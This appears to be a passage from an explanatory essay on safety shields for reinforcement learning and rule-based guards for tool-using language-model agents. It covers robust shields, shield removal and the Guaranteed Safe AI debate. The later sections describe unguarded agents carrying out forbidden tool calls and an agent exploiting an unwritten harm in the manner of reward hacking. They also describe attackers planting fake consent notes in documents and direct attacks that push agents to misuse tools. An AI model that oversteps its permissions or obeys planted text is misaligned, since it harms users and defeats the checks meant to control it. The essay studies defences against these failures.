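*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each single estimate with a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. It then builds the shield for the worst values in those ranges. After n runs without a fall, the 95 per cent range for the probability of a fall extends from 0 to

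1 − 0.025^(1/n).

After 100 runs without a fall, the upper end of the interval for the risk of falling is 0.036, so a shield with a threshold of 0.002 blocks the ledge. The true risk is only half the threshold, but the shield keeps blocking the ledge until there are thousands of runs of data. The upper end is still about 0.0026 after 4,000 runs with four falls, and is just under 0.002 after 8,000 runs with eight falls.

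Experiments with a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game showed the same trade-off. With small or moderate amounts of data, shields based on single estimates often missed the required level of safety, though their agents often earned high rewards. Robust shields met the requirement, but their agents earned less until more data was available. With very few samples in one version of Pac-Man, however, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the measurements.

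No amount of sampling can prove that an outcome is impossible. The paper works around this by assuming that every possible outcome has some minimum probability. If the cart's designer sets this minimum at 1 per cent, 368 clean runs are enough to conclude that the ledge is harmless. But the real ledge has a risk of one in 1,000, so 368 runs would all be clean 69 per cent of the time. To set the minimum, as with the penalty C, the designer must already have some idea of how rare the accident is.

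A robust shield also needs its data in advance, from a simulator or earlier runs. RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method for dividing the permitted risk between steps, can learn while the agent runs. It trains a separate backup policy solely on avoiding violations. The backup takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that looks too risky even if the backup chose every later action.

If the designer knows the probabilities, RECREG enforces the limit from the first step. Otherwise, its guarantee for an estimated world model begins only after the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

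(H/ε)² × |S| × ln(|A||S|/δ).

Here H is the number of steps within which a danger must appear, ε is the tolerated error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ sets the permitted chance that the check is wrong. The cart example uses H = 2, ε = 0.001, |S| = 4, |A| = 2 and δ = 0.05. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the formula requires about 80 million trips along the ledge, with about 80,000 falls. This is a worst-case bound. The calculation with ranges suggests that thousands of runs would be enough for a problem this small, but an agent that has to learn about falls from its own experience will still fall while it learns.

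In small simulated environments, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version for high-dimensional tasks that uses a learned neural network to predict the consequences of actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, this version kept violations low while earning more reward than comparable methods. Its guarantee holds only if the network's predictions are accurate, which the designer was trying to avoid assuming.

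### The shield cannot see the true state

A perfect world model is of little use if the shield can't determine where the cart is. Suppose the depot has two loading bays that look the same in the cart's camera images. A left turn from one leads to the floor route, but a left turn from the other leads to the ledge.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases with a shield that tracks every state that fits the observations so far and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In the depot, the shield would block the left turn until the cart had seen something that distinguishes the bays. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent can gather this kind of information by scanning the whole grid instead of moving, and it did so when the shield blocked two of its moves.

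The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The model must include every transition that can happen. If the only aim is to avoid bad states, it can also include transitions that never happen, which makes the shield stricter but no less safe.

Tracking sets of states could take a lot of computation, because a task with 4,232 states, like one in the study, has about 10¹²⁷⁴ possible sets. In practice, the researchers computed each shield within a few minutes. But they tested small grid worlds, and a warehouse full of people would be much harder to describe.

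The method also requires a correct model of which states could produce each observation. If the camera mistakes the ledge for clear floor and the model doesn't include that mistake, the true state is left out of the set of possible states, and the shield may allow a fatal move. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield cannot ensure a vision system classifies an object correctly. A probabilistic shield can include sensor faults as events with a known probability, but someone has to measure how often they occur.

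### The safety property leaves out a harm

Suppose the warehouse has a third route through the staff break room, worth 9.5 points, on which the cart occasionally runs over someone's foot. The safety property requires only that the cart never fall. The shield blocks the ledge, so the cart goes through the break room, which earns the most reward of the routes left. This resembles the problem of hackable rewards, because the agent gains from a harm the designer forgot to write down.

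Still, a property is easier to write than a reward in some respects. As with the ledge, the designer has to specify which states are unacceptable, but not how bad they are. If the shield tolerates no risk, the designer doesn't have to specify how likely they are either. A new rule can only remove actions, so adding "never enter the break room" leaves the rule about falls intact. Adding a penalty to a reward, however, changes the balance among all its terms, as designers found when they tried to combine several requirements by hand.

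Tests are likely to reveal a rule that is too broad, because it reduces reward or stops the cart from working, but a rule that is too narrow may have no visible effect until someone gets hurt. A rule can also only cover things that the world model includes. If the model contains the cart's position but no people, the designer has to add people to it before writing a rule that protects them.

### Too few safe actions remain

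No shield can enforce a property that every available action breaks. In that case, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends relaxing the property where possible. If an agent ends up outside the safe states during use, the paper suggests a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. These measures keep the system running, but with a weaker guarantee than the designer wanted.

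More often, safe actions exist but the shield blocks too many useful ones. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested shields in a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its own apples before the other does. A strict shield blocked any move with more than a 1 per cent risk of a collision in the near future. The agent therefore had to leave apples alone when there was a slight danger, which gave its opponent time to win. An agent trained with a more lenient shield earned slightly more reward.

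Checking every action also takes time. Corsi and colleagues tested a conventional shield on the five best policies in their simpler navigation task. The shield eliminated the policies' occasional collisions and overrode only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions, but checking every action multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. To reduce this time, the researchers first use a neural-network verifier to find the regions where the policy is provably safe, then run the shield only elsewhere. The designer has to repeat the verification whenever the policy changes.

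The Snake shield instead computes risks while the snake is moving towards the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but 20 steps took about three seconds in the worst case. The computation time has no guaranteed upper limit, so the method suits agents that can safely wait for an answer, such as a cart that can stop at a junction, but not an aircraft, which can't stop in flight.

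### Removing the shield after training

An agent trained behind a post-shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Removing the shield after training to avoid these drawbacks could therefore let the agent take those actions.

Könighofer and colleagues tested whether penalties for blocked actions would solve this. They trained four Snake agents and then had each play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

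| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

Penalties helped, but the agent trained without a shield still played best when no shield was active. The researchers suggest that a penalty for a risky move is harder to learn from than the crash, which may come several moves later. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield also caused more collisions once it was removed.

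Carr and colleagues report better results, although their statement that agents "remain safe" after initial learning is too strong. They averaged the number of violations over six tasks, with 5,000 training runs each:

| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

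The researchers phased the shield out by applying it with a probability that fell over time. The agent then occasionally carried out an unsafe action and was penalized for its real consequences. This may explain why gradual removal worked much better than sudden removal.

The two studies also used very different baselines. In Snake, the unshielded agent learned to play well. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, rewards were rare and the agent could see only part of its surroundings, so unshielded agents often learned little, and agents that started with a shield had a large advantage. Neither study supports removing a shield where a single violation is unacceptable. Even the gradual method led to a few violations, and only the agents that kept their shields had none.

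### Rules for language-model agents

Most of the shields described so far protect robots or game characters in worlds with a known list of states. A language-model agent may send emails, move money or delete files, and nobody can list all the consequences. But the agent usually acts through tools, so a program can inspect each call before it takes effect.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a simple language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. Before a bank transfer, for example, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or prompt the model to reconsider.

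The researchers wrote rules for a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. The rules reduced the share of dangerous tasks it completed from as much as 79 per cent in a hazard category to zero, and its success on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. On risky programming tasks, the rules caught over 90 per cent of the dangerous code. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results are weak evidence of how well such rules would work against hazards nobody had described.

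A language model, OpenAI's o1, also wrote rules. For the household robot, about 96 per cent of what these rules blocked was unsafe, but they caught only 71 per cent of the unsafe cases. One rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine. In the programming tasks, some rules protected only the files named in the examples. Automatic rule-writing saves work, but it can miss unsafe cases, just as a human designer can forget them.

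*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger proof for a later system. The system's rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and can refer to earlier events, such as "the customer has confirmed this exact exchange". If information is missing, the program denies the call. The researchers proved that it allows a call only when the written rules permit it.

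This proof also depends on trustworthy inputs. An attacker might hide a note in a document saying that the customer has already agreed. The program therefore checks for consent in the company's database and a separate confirmation record, not in text returned by tools. In the experiments, another language model produced those confirmations from the conversation and sometimes got them wrong.

The researchers ran five models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with it they carried out none. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the guard only refused a call. When it also explained which rule the call had broken, success was 70.9 per cent, which is not a statistically significant drop.

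The written rules didn't cover the whole policy, though. A language model that judged the conversations against the policy's original text found violations in 9.7 per cent of unguarded conversations and 6.5 per cent of those with the guard and its explanations. Some of these findings were the judge's mistakes, while others involved requirements that nobody had turned into a rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise says that its rules can be wrong or incomplete, even though they always give the same answer to the same question.

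On a second benchmark, attackers tried to make the agents misuse their tools. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The agents were allowed only to read information, so any task that required changing something failed. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. The large drop in success on legitimate tasks therefore came from the permissions the researchers chose, not from the guard's checks.

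Blocking an action sometimes makes an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where blocking raised task success because the forbidden action would have corrupted a record and made the task impossible to finish.

A check on tool calls won't stop an agent from doing harm in its reply, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In customer service and travel, attacks whose harm was in the reply succeeded in 30.2 per cent of guarded conversations and 41.0 per cent of unguarded ones.

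Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, distinguishes rules that a program can check exactly from rules that require judgment. A program can add up transfers and stop them at a daily cap, or block all messages after a user withdraws access. But the rule "never send personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires a person or a model to recognise personal data, and a language model doing this will make mistakes.

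Suppose one email in 1,000 contains personal data, and a judge model catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of harmless emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it would miss five leaks and block 1,998 harmless messages. A stricter setting reduces the leaks but blocks more harmless mail, and Ray proves that no rule using the same information can beat the best available trade-off. Records from an agent that ran without such a guard may not show how the guard will perform in practice, because an agent may try something else when it is refused.

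Checks of this kind can't enforce some requirements. One of Ray's examples is "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." The program can't take back a payment if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it. Unlike a daily cap, this rule is not a safety property in the sense used for shields.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

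*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Shields are a small-scale example, and Ray places recent guards for tool-using agents in the same programme.

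Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson argued that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. For example, proving that an AI system will never help create a dangerous virus would require predicting what new molecules do inside a human body. Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles in time.

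The proposal has a partial answer, because it claims guarantees only relative to a world model, and that model must include its own uncertainty. A designer can give the cart a generous stopping distance without knowing the exact friction of the floor, just as engineers add a safety margin to a bridge. But this works only where someone can put sensible bounds on what they don't know. If the bounds had to cover every possible effect of a new molecule, the verifier would probably reject everything, much as the robust method couldn't produce a shield for Pac-Man when it had too little data.

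Another option is to restrict what the AI system can do. If it can only propose delivery schedules, the world model needs to cover little more than the warehouse. This makes a guarantee more realistic, but the system is much less useful than a general one, and the restriction doesn't protect against unrestricted systems that other people build.

By late 2026, the verifier was the most advanced of the three parts. Sankar and colleagues could prove that their program enforces its written rules, and an AI coding tool had helped build one of the leading neural-network verifiers. This is some evidence against Dickson's doubts about help from AI, but only with regard to the proofs.

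World models remain much more limited. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles uncertainty rigorously but requires a finite description of everything relevant to safety. The rules for language-model agents mostly don't model the world beyond the tool call. Sankar and colleagues' program can establish that a customer was entitled to a refund under the written rules, but it doesn't predict what happens after the money leaves the account.
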